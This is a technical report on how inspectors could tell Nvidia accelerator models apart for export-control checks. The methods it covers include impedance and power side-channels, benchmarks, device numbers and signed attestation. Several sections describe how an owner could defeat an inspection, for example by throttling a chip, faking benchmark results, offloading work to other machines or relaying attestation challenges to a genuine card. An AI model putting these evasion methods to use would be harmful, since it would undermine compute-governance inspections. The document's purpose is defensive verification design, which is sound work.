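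Ageing would cause false alarms in a check of a chip's model. A genuine H100 that had run at full load for three years might differ from a new reference chip for the same reason that the aged microcontrollers did. An inspectorate would therefore need reference chips with different amounts of wear.

Impedance could nevertheless reveal fused-off units, which a photograph cannot show. If these units receive no power, their transistors should add little to the impedance of a running chip. An H20 has far fewer working units than an H100, so the two might give different readings. This is only a hypothesis. The capacitors on a board that supplies 700 watts could hide the difference, and a test on a microcontroller does not show whether they would.

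### Radio signals and power use

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a related method. Chuang, Lai and Griffith (2025), in *Counterfeit IC Detection Using RF Excited Signals and AI-assisted Classification*, propose sending radio signals at a chip and using machine learning to classify what it sends back. They want a system that is cheap, quick to set up and good at catching fakes, but they acknowledge that radio signatures normally require precise equipment and a wide range of frequencies. Their abstract gives no accuracy figures and does not name any chips that they tested.

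Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, measured how a chip's power use changes while it encrypts data. Although the title says "at Scale", they tested only one XMEGA microcontroller, in a single session. They recorded 2,000 power traces with normal firmware and 2,000 with tampered firmware, and trained a neural network on 1,600 of the normal traces to recognise unusual ones. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of normal traces, the network flagged 93.2 percent of the tampered ones. At 5 percent, it flagged 97.1 percent.

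The first experiment used only one device, although the paper describes the result as catching 93.2 percent of tampered devices. The experiment therefore cannot show how much genuine chips differ from one another, which largely determines the false-alarm rate in an inspection. It also did not include a counterfeit or a second chip model. It tested for tampered firmware, and the detection rate varied greatly with the kind of tampering. At the 1 percent setting, the network caught every trace from a Trojan that ran extra calculations but only 53 percent of traces from firmware that changed one bit of the output. It never caught a hidden command, because the chip did not run that command during the test.

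The result for the hidden command raises another doubt. For each kind of tampering, the researchers report an AUC, the probability that a tampered trace looks more unusual than a normal one. Guessing would give 0.5. They call the hidden command's AUC chance-level, but their table lists it as 0, which would mean that every trace with the hidden command looked more normal than every trace from the normal firmware. If the 0 is not a mistake, something other than the encryption must have changed between the recordings, such as the temperature or the layout of the recompiled program, and that change could have affected the other results too.

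Applying this method to accelerators would take much new work. Thummala and colleagues say that a network trained on one chip will not work on a different design, and that changing the firmware, clock speed or voltage may require retraining. Ageing test equipment and changes in the surroundings may require recalibration. An inspector would also have to control an H100's clock speed and power limit before comparing traces.

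The table summarises the experiments. Only the teardowns used accelerators, so the last two columns are inferences for every other method.

| Method | Chips examined | Damage | A100 or H100? | H100 or H20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared (bunnie studios) | two processors, 130 and 22 nm | none | should work | no |
| X-ray ptychography (Levi and Aeppli) | 22 nm Intel processor, 16 nm chip and others | cutting or thinning | should work | no |
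| Electron microscopy (Puschner and colleagues) | four small chips, 90 to 28 nm | destroys the chip | should work | only if the fuses are readable |
| Teardown (TechInsights) | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | destroys the chip | should work | no |
| Impedance (Safa and colleagues) | 22 genuine microcontrollers, two aged, one damaged | none | untested | untested |
| Power use (Thummala and colleagues) | one microcontroller | none | untested | untested |

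### Recognising a model and recognising one chip

An inspector can use electrical measurements to check whether a chip is an H100, or whether it is the same chip that a colleague measured last year. The first check requires a feature that all H100s share and other models lack. The second requires small differences between individual H100s, which arise by accident during manufacturing. Safa and colleagues averaged out such differences because they interfered with finding abnormal chips, but someone trying to recognise a particular chip would want to keep them.

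Suppose that a reading averages μ₁ for H100s and μ₂ for H20s, and that both follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ. If the inspector puts the dividing line halfway between the averages, the share of each model that ends up on the wrong side is

error = Φ(−|μ₁ − μ₂| / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An error of 10 percent in each direction requires the averages to be about 2.6 standard deviations apart, and an error of 1 percent requires about 4.7. To find the real gap for impedance, a laboratory would have to measure a few dozen cards of each model. None of the electrical studies made such a comparison, even for microcontrollers.

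A signature can identify an individual H100 only if it varies much more between H100s than between repeated measurements of the same one. That signature may still not identify the model, if H100s differ from each other as much as they differ from H20s. Photographs of the layout can identify the die design but not the individual chip, because every GH100 die has the same design. The timing of a chip's calculations can serve as a fingerprint of that individual chip.

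An inspectorate could combine the two by establishing a card's model thoroughly once, recording its electrical signature, and checking only the signature on later visits. This would catch an owner who swapped the card after the first measurement, but not one who had swapped it before. The signature would also have to stay stable over years of use, and Safa and colleagues changed a microcontroller's signature in nine days by running the chip at too high a voltage.

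## Performance benchmarks as a test of the declared model

An H100 and an H20 look the same on camera, but the H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices almost seven times as fast. An inspector can detect that difference with a benchmark, a program that gives a chip a fixed task and times it. A benchmark takes minutes and does no damage. It is very good at catching a weak chip sold as a strong one, but much less useful for catching a strong chip declared as a weak one, because the owner can slow the chip down.

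### What to measure

Multiplying two square matrices with n rows each takes about 2n³ operations, so

speed = 2n³ / time

With n = 8,192, the task takes 1.1 trillion operations. An H100 SXM running at its rated 989 TFLOPS would finish in 1.1 milliseconds, and an H20 at 148 TFLOPS would take 7.4 milliseconds.

The matrices have to be large, or the test will measure memory bandwidth instead of tensor core speed. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. At 16 bits per number, the chip has to move at least 6n² bytes to read both matrices and write the result, which works out to n/3 operations per byte. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* calculates that an H100 NVL can perform about 214 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Matrices with fewer than about 640 rows would leave its tensor cores idle some of the time, while 8,192 rows provide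 about thirteen times as many operations per byte as it takes to keep them busy.

An inspector should repeat the test at several numerical precisions, because Nvidia limits a chip's speed at each one separately. For example, the B200 and the B300 differ greatly in speed at 64 bits but not at 16 bits.

To measure memory size, the inspector fills the memory with random numbers and reads them back. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a card with 80 GB cannot hold 96 GB of them. Reading the size from the driver is easier but less trustworthy, and the units can mislead. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) reports that the driver showed 179 GiB on each B200 and 269 GiB on each B300, which are the advertised 192 and 288 GB in binary units.

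To measure memory bandwidth, the inspector times a program that reads and writes an array much larger than the chip's cache. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* measured 90 percent of the rated bandwidth on an A100 and 91 percent on an H800 PCIe card. *TileBench* (2026) measured 6.54 TB/s on a B200, which is 82 percent of the advertised 8 TB/s.

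Measuring chip-to-chip bandwidth requires timing a copy between two linked cards. Nvidia's quoted link speeds add both directions together, so an inspector who compared a one-way copy with the quoted speed would reject every genuine H100. A one-way copy cannot exceed 450 GB/s between H100s or 200 GB/s between H800s.

### Why chips run below their rated speed

During a long matrix multiplication, the power limit usually sets the speed. When a card reaches its limit, the firmware lowers the clock until power use falls back to it. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, express this as

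time ≈ energy used / power limit

Anything that uses energy therefore slows the chip, even moving data while the chip is calculating. On a B200 running Nvidia's software library, moving data took 17.9 percent of the energy of a large 8-bit matrix multiplication. Liu and colleagues wrote a program that moves less data. Across 60 matrix shapes, it was on average 4.9 percent faster than the best option in Nvidia's library on a B200, and 6.6 percent faster on an H100 NVL. A benchmark built on the library therefore slightly understates how fast these chips can run.

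*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* reports tests of an H800 PCIe card with a rated 16-bit speed of 756.5 TFLOPS. The measured speed depended heavily on how the researchers ran the test.

| Instructions | Numbers in the matrices | Length of run | Speed (TFLOPS) | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| older type, which also runs on earlier chips | not stated | short | 491 | 65% |
| designed for this generation | zeros | short | 729 | 96% |
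| designed for this generation | random | short | 665 | 88% |
| designed for this generation | random | continuous | 583 | 77% |

Random numbers make more transistors switch than zeros do, which uses more power. With zeros the H800 card stayed below 200 watts, and with random numbers it quickly reached its 350-watt limit. An inspector who let the owner choose the numbers could be badly misled. For example, an H100 PCIe card, which has as many compute units as this H800, might reach 729 TFLOPS on zeros, more than an H100 SXM would usually sustain on random numbers.

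The choice of program also affects 64-bit results. In *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), two programs doing the same 64-bit calculation on an H100 reached 84.6 and 46.8 percent of the chip's peak. Measuring tools can also distort the result. Liu and colleagues warn that Nsight Compute, Nvidia's performance analysis tool, fixes the clock at a base speed by default, so its timings do not show how fast the chip normally runs.

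Complete AI applications are a poor way to identify a chip's model. Zand and colleagues found that a server with eight B200s was 5.6 times as fast as one with eight B300s on ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, but 17 percent slower on another, ViT-Large. They suspect that Nvidia had not yet tuned its software for the B300, or that starting many small tasks took too long. In a test of text generation, one B300 server took 2.1 times as long as another to produce its first word because they ran different versions of the same program. SemiAnalysis also expected the H20 to generate text faster than the H100, so a text-generation test might not expose an H20 sold as an H100.

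Published measurements can be wrong as well. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) lists an H200 at 1,515 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, although the chip's dense peak is 989. The listed figure is almost exactly twice the 756.5 TFLOPS of the PCIe version of the H100, so the column may contain sparse ratings for a different card. The paper also gives two 16-bit speeds for the B200, 965 TFLOPS in one table and 1,930 in another. An inspectorate would need to run its own benchmark on genuine chips before using it to judge other chips.

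### Differences between cards of the same model

Genuine cards of the same model do not all run at the same speed. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) tested more than 90 percent of the GPUs in five large computing centres, each of which used a single model. Performance varied by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent, and a few GPUs were as much as 1.5 times slower than the median. These were older chips, so the figures may not apply exactly to an H100.

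Small manufacturing differences mean some chips need more power than others to run at a given clock speed. Uneven cooling adds to the variation, since a hot chip slows down to protect itself, although *PAL* (2024) notes that temperature does not explain all of it. The variation is larger for heavy computation, such as a matrix benchmark. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, one H200 consistently drew about 10 percent more memory power than the others.

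The server also affects performance. Nvidia says training routinely runs 8 to 12 percent slower on its partners' clusters than on its own reference design with identical chips. Zand and colleagues found that two B200 servers differed by up to 14 percent, while two B300 servers differed by no more than 1.1 percent on the same image tests.

### Which test separates which pair

A benchmark exposes a false chip when it measures something the declared model does better than the real one. The table lists these advantages for seven pairs of declared and real models, using Nvidia's ratings where they exist. "None" means the declared model is no better than the real one on any of the usual measures.

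| Pair | First passed off as second | Second passed off as first |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and H100 | 16-bit speed (312 against 989 TFLOPS) | none |
| H20 and H100 | 16-bit speed (148 against 989 TFLOPS) | memory size (80 against 96 GB) and bandwidth (3.35 against 4.0 TB/s) |
| H800 and H100 | link speed (400 against 900 GB/s) | none |
| H100 and H200 | memory size (80 against 141 GB) and bandwidth (3.35 against 4.8 TB/s) | none |
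| H20 and H200 | 16-bit speed (148 against 989 TFLOPS) and memory size (96 against 141 GB) | none |
| H200 and B200 | 16-bit speed (989 against 2,250 TFLOPS) and memory size (141 against 192 GB) | 64-bit matrix speed (about 40 against 67 TFLOPS) |
| B200 and B300 | memory size (192 against 288 GB) | 64-bit speed (1.2 against 37 TFLOPS) |

An H20 sold as an H100 would pass both memory tests, so the inspector has to measure its arithmetic speed. The H800 requires a test of the link between cards, because its 16-bit speed and memory match the H100's. Sellers' specification lists give the H800 only about 1 TFLOPS of 64-bit arithmetic, compared with 34 for the H100. If those figures are right, an inspector could tell the two apart by testing a single card.

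Memory tests can also expose an H100 declared as an H20, even though the H100 is the stronger chip for most purposes. A genuine H20 running at 90 percent of its rated bandwidth would reach 3.6 TB/s, which is more than the standard H100's rated maximum. Slowing the H100 down would not hide the mismatch, because its bandwidth is already too low. The H100 NVL would be harder to detect, because its 94 GB of memory and 3.9 TB/s of bandwidth are very close to the H20's figures.

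Testing a B200 declared as an H200 is less straightforward. The tensor cores in the H100 and H200 process 64-bit numbers at up to 67 TFLOPS, and the newer B200 is slower at this. If an H200 reached 84.6 percent of that peak, as the better program did on an H100, it would run at about 57 TFLOPS, well above the B200's maximum. However, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured 44.8 TFLOPS on a B200 and 34 on an H200. The H200 is rated at 34 TFLOPS without its tensor cores, so their program may not have used them. An inspector whose program left them unused would accept the B200 as a genuine H200.

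### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark for a declared H100 must be low enough for a slow but genuine H100 to pass and high enough to exclude the weaker chip. An H100 SXM would reach about 730 TFLOPS at the average clock speed that Pedersen and colleagues measured during a long matrix multiplication, if its tensor cores were never idle. Liu and colleagues put utilisation at about 95 percent, so a typical H100 SXM should sustain about 700 TFLOPS.

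A pass mark of 300 TFLOPS would separate H100s from H20s very well. An H100 running at two-thirds of the typical speed would still reach 467 TFLOPS, while an H20 would have to run at twice its rated speed to pass. Some cards do exceed their rated speed because they run at a higher clock than the manufacturer advertises. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* reports 358 TFLOPS for an RTX 4090 rated at 330. But that is only 8 percent over the rating, so the miss rate for undisguised H20s should be practically zero. The false-alarm rate would be the share of H100s that are broken or badly cooled.

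Separating an H100 SXM from an H100 PCIe is much harder. Suppose the SXM averages 700 TFLOPS and the PCIe 583, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 7 percent. The spread is an assumption, chosen to show how the errors trade off.

| Pass mark (TFLOPS) | Genuine SXM cards that fail | PCIe cards that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 34% |
| 640 | 11% | 8% |
| 680 | 34% | 1% |

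No pass mark works well here. With a mark of 640, an inspector who tested 22 genuine SXM cards would wrongly fail two or three of them. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) reports that a GPU that is slower than its peers stays slower, so running the test ten times on each card would not help much. The inspector would do better to measure memory bandwidth, which is much higher on the SXM, or to check the card's shape, which differs between the two versions.

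### What a slow result leaves open

If hardware correctly solves a new problem in a given time, it must be at least fast enough to do so, but a slow result doesn't show that it can't run faster. A test of 16-bit arithmetic speed alone therefore cannot prove that a chip is no better than an H20.

A US rule requires that H200s bound for China not exceed their declared performance in a laboratory test. If the laboratory relied on a benchmark, a B200 slowed to an H200's speed would pass unless the laboratory also checked whether the chip could reach the H200's 64-bit speed. The laboratory can avoid limits set in the original server by testing the card in its own server, but a limit stored on the card would remain.

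Lowering a chip's power limit does not slow its computation and memory equally, so it is not enough to disguise a fast chip as a slower model. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* tested 16 H100s and H200s at power limits from 200 to 700 watts. Between 500 and 700 watts, each extra 100 watts made 64-bit matrix multiplication about 10 percent faster. But the H100's memory bandwidth stayed at its peak even at 200 watts. An H100 declared as an A100 and slowed only through its power limit would therefore still read memory at about 3 TB/s, while a real A100 cannot exceed 2 TB/s. The owner could slow the memory tests in some other way, so a result that matches an A100 would not rule out a disguised H100.

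Another approach is to count the clock cycles an operation takes instead of measuring the chip's speed. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture* reports that the A100 took 208 cycles to fetch data from the nearer half of its main cache, and the H800 took 258. Lowering the clock speed makes each cycle longer but should leave the number of cycles about the same, so an H100 slowed to an A100's speed would probably still need about 258. However, the chip counts the cycles, so the inspector must trust the software that reads the counter. The method also seems unlikely to distinguish an H100 from an H20, because both use the same die.

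A power meter can show whether a slow chip is running below its capacity. The B300s drew only 36 percent of their maximum power on ConvNeXt, where they performed badly, and 95 percent on ViT-Large. Zand and colleagues concluded that the chips had been idle for much of the ConvNeXt test. An inspector who saw the same pattern in a chip declared as an H20 would have good reason to look more closely. But low power use does not prove deception, since those B300s were genuine and nobody had slowed them on purpose. High power use would not rule out deception either, since the chip could be doing other work during the test.

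The power meter has to be outside the chip, because the owner may control the software that reads the built-in sensor. Baker and colleagues propose such meters but expect that operators could get around them until researchers have made substantial progress. One of the problems they list is predicting how much power a task should use on given hardware. To check a chip declared as an H20, an inspectorate could start by measuring how much power genuine H20s use on the same task.

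### Faked results

An owner can also cheat by making a weak chip seem to pass the benchmark. Most of these tricks rely on the owner controlling part of the test.

If the owner knows the problem in advance, the machine can simply return a stored answer. Fresh random matrices prevent this. The inspector then has to check the answer without repeating the whole calculation, and the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheap way to do so. If the chip says that A × B = C, the inspector picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether

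A × (B × r) = C × r

For matrices with 8,192 rows, this takes about 2,700 times fewer operations than the full multiplication, so a laptop can do it. Each check catches a wrong answer at least half of the time, and ten checks with different lists would miss fewer than one in a thousand wrong answers. Real chips round their results, so the two sides will differ slightly. The inspector has to allow for normal 16-bit rounding but reject the larger errors that come from secretly using 8-bit numbers to double the speed.

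A chip can return the correct answer while doing less arithmetic than the benchmark counts. Strassen's method, published in 1969, multiplies two matrices using seven multiplications of smaller matrices instead of eight. Using it once could make a chip appear as much as 14 percent faster than it is. An H20 would then appear to run at about 169 TFLOPS, still far below a pass mark of 300.

The owner could also have another machine compute the answer. Sending two 16-bit matrices with 8,192 rows over a 100-gigabit-per-second network connection takes about 21 milliseconds. An H100 needs only 1.6 milliseconds to multiply them, so the delay would be obvious. But if the inspector tries to save time by supplying a short random number from which the server generates the matrices, the owner has to send only that number, and the delay could become too short to notice. Larger matrices also help the owner,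 because computation grows faster than data. Disconnecting the server from every network is a simpler and stronger defence.

The inspector needs to test one card with no other accelerators connected to it, because several weak chips in the same server could share the work. Three H20s have a combined rated speed of 444 TFLOPS, enough to reach a 300 TFLOPS pass mark. Feeding the result of each multiplication into the next would force the chips to exchange data at every step, but this would not be enough to prevent sharing, since the H20's full-speed link could transfer an entire 8,192-row matrix in about 0.3 milliseconds. The link can't be tested while the card is isolated, so a suspected H800 would need a separate test with a second card.

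Finally, the owner's server could report a false time. A long test timed with an independent clock solves this problem. A job that takes an H100 ten minutes would take an H20 at least 47 minutes, so an ordinary watch is accurate enough. Each multiplication should use the result of the previous one so that the chip cannot skip any, and the inspector should check some of the intermediate results.

Inspectors can avoid most of these problems by bringing their own server, software and clock. This is easy for a PCIe card, but for an SXM module they would have to transport a purpose-built server or take the module to a laboratory that has one. If they must use the operator's server, they should at least disconnect it, look inside it and install their own software. They would still be trusting the server's built-in firmware.

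### Rented chips and fingerprints in the output

Customers who rent accelerators over the internet cannot do any of this, because the owner keeps the machine, and some sellers misstate their hardware. In 2024 io.net, a marketplace that rents out other people's graphics cards, found that some suppliers had registered cards that did not exist to collect rewards. The company regularly used computing puzzles to check that registered devices were real. Such puzzles can expose a missing card or a very slow one, but a supplier could solve them on faster hardware elsewhere.

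A customer can also look for clues to the GPU's identity in a model's outputs. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to identify a GPU from small rounding differences. Computers round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. GPU designs and their software order these steps differently. The researchers asked language models to produce random words, collected the probabilities the models gave each word, and trained a classifier to recognise the patterns in the digits.

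The method worked well when the researchers knew which AI model was running. It distinguished an A100 from an A6000, a workstation card, without error. In a harder test with 18 combinations of GPU, number format and program, the classifier used 256 requests and identified the right combination 83.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. An answer with the right GPU but the wrong program counted as an error. In a test on rented servers with commonly used software, the classifier was right 99.1 percent of the time across 16 combinations involving the A40 and the L40. The A40 has the same die as the fake RTX 4090s that repair technicians have compared with genuine ones, and the L40 has the same die as the genuine cards, so the method might catch a similar fraud in a data centre.

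The method is much weaker when the AI model is unknown. For language models, Zhang and colleagues tested only whether it could recognise the number format. Its average accuracy ranged from 23 to 60 percent, and guessing would give 25 percent. An inspector can avoid this problem by choosing the model. The number of requests the server handles at once also changes the digits, so the inspector would have to control it. An owner could add random noise to the answers to hide the pattern.

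Rounding differences do not depend on speed, so they could help detect downward substitution. An H100 that its owner had slowed to match an A100 should still round like an H100. Rounding seems unlikely to distinguish an H100 from an H20, although Zhang and colleagues did not test an H20. They could not separate the Quadro RTX 8000 from the GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, because both did their calculations in the same way. Nvidia built these two cards from one die with different numbers of working units, as it did with the H100 and H20.

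Timing can reveal differences even between two cards of the same model. DrawnApart, a technique published by Laor and colleagues in 2022, measures small differences in speed between the compute units of a graphics chip while it draws shapes in a web browser. It could tell apart computers with identical hardware, and adding it to an existing method of tracking browsers extended the typical tracking time by up to 67 percent. The researchers tested it on ordinary personal computers, so an inspectorate that wanted to use it to recognise a particular H100 on a later visit would first have to find out whether the pattern persists when temperature, power limit and software change.

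## What a chip reports about itself

A working accelerator can report its own model. A server's administrator can run the command nvidia-smi, which lists the name, serial number and firmware version of every Nvidia card inside within seconds. This check distinguishes some models that other tests confuse, such as the H100 and the H800. But an ordinary reply is plain text that reaches the inspector through software the owner controls, so the owner could alter it. Nvidia's data-centre chips from the Hopper generation onward, starting with the H100, can also sign a reply with a secret key, which makes the reply much harder to fake.

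### Identifiers in an ordinary reply

The table lists the most useful identifiers in Nvidia's manual for nvidia-smi. The manual defines each one but rarely gives its storage location, so most entries in the last two columns are inferences.

| Identifier | What it describes | Where it sits | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | the model | driver or firmware | whoever controls the server's software or the card's firmware |
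| Device number | the model | chip, or firmware on older cards | on older cards, anyone able to rewrite the firmware |
| Firmware (VBIOS) version | the firmware on the board | firmware memory | the owner, within the versions that the chip accepts |
| Board part number | the version of the board | InfoROM | anyone able to rewrite the InfoROM |
| Board serial number | one board | InfoROM and a printed label | the same people, and anyone at all for the label |
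| UUID and PDI | one chip | die | nobody after manufacture |

The InfoROM is a small permanent store of settings on the board. Nvidia's *Device Queries* confirms that it holds the board part number, and it probably holds the serial number too. Each chip also has two unique numbers, the UUID and the PDI. The UUID does not appear on any label.

Nvidia calls the serial number and the UUID immutable, but the owner of a server could replace the driver or nvidia-smi with a version that prints any number the owner likes. An inspector can avoid that problem by putting the card in a trusted server, but would still see a false value if someone had rewritten the card's firmware or InfoROM.

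The serial number identifies the board, and the UUID identifies the chip. If a repair shop moves a chip to another board, the card will show the new board's serial number and the UUID of a chip that was originally on a different board. Neither number looks wrong by itself, so to detect the swap an inspector would need the manufacturer's record of which chip left the factory on which board.

A guide from Nvidia (2023) explains how to find a card's serial number. It is on a bar-coded label on the rear plate, near the mounting bracket, and the driver also reports it. So do some baseboard management controllers, small separate computers that administrators use to manage a server even when its operating system is off. The controller gives the inspector a second reading that does not pass through the driver, although the owner administers the controller too. The controller may not name the model.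 In the guide's sample reply, the model field for one accelerator contains only "Generic Ampere", the A100's generation, so the inspector would have to look up the part number.

If the label and the two readings disagree, someone may have moved the label from another card, but agreement proves little.

### Device numbers

When a computer starts, each card on its PCIe connection identifies itself with a vendor number and a device number, so that the operating system can choose a driver. Nvidia publishes a list of its device numbers with its open-source driver. The copy kept by Debian, a Linux distribution, lists separate four-digit hexadecimal device numbers for the Chinese-market models.

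| Model | Device number | Chinese-market version | Device number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM, 80 GB | 20B2 | A800 SXM, 80 GB | 20F3 |
| A100 PCIe, 80 GB | 20B5 | A800 PCIe, 80 GB | 20F5 |
| H100 SXM, 80 GB | 2330 | H800 | 2324 |
| H100 SXM, 80 GB | 2330 | H20 | 2329 |
| H100 PCIe | 2331 | H800 PCIe | 2322 |
| H100 NVL | 2321 | H800 NVL | 233A |
| H200 | 2335 | none listed | – |

The device number is most useful where physical tests are weakest, such as in telling an H100, which reports 2330, from an H800, which reports 2324. It works equally well whether the label names a more powerful model or a less powerful one. An H100 labeled as an H20 would still report 2330, even if its owner slowed it down, unless someone had also interfered with the reply.

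Some models share a device number. The A2 and the A16, two small data-centre cards, both report 25B6, and only another code, the subsystem number, distinguishes them. An inspector should therefore record both numbers.

Green (2026), in *[PATCH 7/9] gpu/cuda*, a message to other programmers, noted that neither Nvidia's list nor the main public database was complete. Green's own list includes a version of the H20 with newer HBM3e memory, numbered 232C. That number is missing from Debian's copy of Nvidia's list, which came with driver version 555.58.02, so an inspector with only that older list could mistake a genuine H20 for a fake.

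### Cards that named a better model

For years, sellers of cheap graphics cards altered the firmware of old cards to make them report a newer model. bit-tech's *Fake Nvidia GTX 660 boards appear in Germany* describes cards sold as the GeForce GTX 660 that contained the much slower chip of the GT 440. They reached ordinary shops. According to DVHardware, a German distributor had bought them in good faith from the Dutch brand Point of View, which blamed its Chinese suppliers. A quick benchmark exposed the cards, but none of these companies seems to have run one.

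Later fakes followed the same pattern. PCGamesN reported cards on eBay, some as cheap as €54, that were sold as the GTX 1060 but contained the chip of the old GTS 450. The forgers had changed the name in the firmware and scratched the markings off the chips. Gamers Nexus bought a supposed GTX 1050 and found that it contained a GK106, a die from 2012. The GPU-Z program still listed the card as a GTX 1050.

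In 2018, GPU-Z began putting "[FAKE]" before the name of any card that contained one of 14 older dies but identified itself as something else, according to btarunr's *TechPowerUp GPU-Z v2.12.0 Released*. The program could recognise these dies even in a card that identified itself as a model Nvidia had not yet released. Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards* reported that most such fakes were sold in China.

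The warning appears when the die that GPU-Z detects does not match the card's device number. It has also appeared for genuine cards. In the forum thread *Why does the GPU-Z show that my graphics card is fake?*, a user described three NVS 300 office cards bought from different eBay sellers. Their device number belonged to the GT218 die, and the model should have had 16 cores, but GPU-Z detected a GT216 die with 24 cores. The program's author concluded that the cards seemed genuine and that Nvidia had used a different die in them, and promised to remove the warning.

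Before reaching that conclusion, the author had doubted that the cards were fakes, because they exceeded their specification. That reasoning is sensible for someone protecting buyers, but an inspector looking for strong chips declared as weak ones would have to treat the same finding as suspicious.

GPU-Z's method works only if the false model and the real one have different dies, so it would not expose an H20 whose firmware identified it as an H100. People also still alter firmware. heise online noted that RTX 4090s with twice the normal memory are circulating in China, and took this as a sign that modifying a card's firmware is not a major obstacle there.

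### How a chip signs its reply

Attestation replaces the plain text with a signed statement. Only the holder of a private key can sign it, but anyone can have the matching public key and use it to check the signature.

Nvidia built attestation for cloud customers who want to hide their data from the server's owner. In the set-up described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the accelerator starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its link to the server's main processor, and the customer checks signed reports from both before trusting either. An inspector using the standard set-up would therefore need a server whose main processor also supports confidential computing.

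*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study, and *EnclaveX* (2026) give the steps for the accelerator:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia sets a secret identity key in the die with fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Whenever the chip starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to make another pair of keys, the attestation keys. A measurement is a short number calculated from the code, and it changes if anyone alters the code.
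3. The chip signs the public attestation key with its identity key.
4. The verifier, which is the program checking the chip, sends a random number that it has never used before. An owner cannot answer with an old recording, because the recording would contain the wrong number.
5. The chip returns a report that contains the random number and the measurements, signed with the private attestation key.
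6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of expected values.

Nvidia publishes the expected values on a public server. A wiki page of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, shows separate entries for the driver and the firmware on the board. Anyone can make the comparison without understanding the firmware, but a match shows only that the code is on Nvidia's list, not what the code does. In a post on Nvidia's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had worked through the steps still had to ask what the driver values covered.

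The result is a set of separate findings, which according to Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include whether a certificate's status is good, revoked or unknown, and whether the answer about revocation is fresh. Inspectors would have to agree in advance on how to treat "unknown", which could mean only that the verifier got no answer from Nvidia's service. They might often see it, since the server under test should be disconnected from every network, but they could avoid this by copying the signed report to their own computer and checking the certificates there.

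A healthy, genuine chip can fail attestation if the driver is outdated. Some Hopper chips can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by setting fuses, which changes their measurements. Nvidia warned in an advisory that drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise this change, so attestation can fail with an error about mismatched measurements. An inspector who sees this error should repeat the test with a newer driver before accusing anyone.

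The same advisory shows that the measurements depend on at least some of the fuses. If those include the fuses that disable compute units, an H20 and an H100 would produce different values. Nvidia could settle this by publishing which fuses affect the measurements.

### What a valid signature proves

If every step succeeds, a chip with a key certified by Nvidia answered this challenge while running firmware that is on Nvidia's list. That rules out a plastic die, a cloned chip and an old gaming card with a false name. It also rules out an A100 passed off as an H100, because the A100 is from the generation before Hopper.

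Attestation may not distinguish an H100 from an H20. *EnclaveX* describes the result as proof that the part is a Hopper chip made by Nvidia and running in confidential mode, and both models fit that description. One of the five certificates is called the model certificate, but "model" could mean the die design. At least one of Nvidia's reference entries for drivers is named after the GH100 die, which the H100, H200 and H20 share. If the model certificate also identifies only the die, it would be the same for all three. The inspector would then have to rely on a difference in the firmware, or ask Nvidia which product it sold with that chip's identity key.

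With such a record, attestation would expose a chip passed off as either a more powerful model or a less powerful one. An H100 slowed to look like an H20 would still sign with an H100's key, and its owner could not give it an H20's key.

The signature does not show where the key is. A server could pass the challenge to a genuine H20 in another room and return its reply as if it came from the card being tested. The random number would be correct because the genuine chip signed it. An operator could use one genuine chip to answer for hundreds of others. Recording the identity certificate behind each reply would expose this, since the same certificate would keep appearing. But an operator with one genuine H20 for every disguised H100 could still pass.

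Scher and Thiergart, discussing chips that report their own location, warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could forge its reports. They also think existing chips may not be secure enough against attackers with a state's resources. In 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a person with physical access to a server undermined the attestation of its main processor and, through it, Nvidia's attestation. Nvidia responded that physical security measures reduce the risk.

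An owner can also avoid the test by declaring an H100 as an A100, which cannot produce this kind of report and so would not be expected to supply a signature. A photograph of the die would reveal that substitution. For models that support attestation, an agreement could treat a refusal to attest as a failed test.

### Tying the reply to the card

The simplest way to establish that the reply comes from the card being inspected is to test the card in a server that the inspectorate owns, with no other accelerator and no network connection. If a valid reply arrives, the key must be in that card. The inspector can confirm this by removing the card and sending another challenge, which should go unanswered. If inspectors have to use the operator's server, as they might for an SXM module, they should look inside it for a hidden accelerator or a radio link.

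Timing the reply is a weaker defence. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a helper 1,000 kilometres away would add at least 10 milliseconds, and a helper in the next room would add almost nothing. If signing takes a chip a few hundred milliseconds, and the time varies a little, the inspector would not notice either delay.

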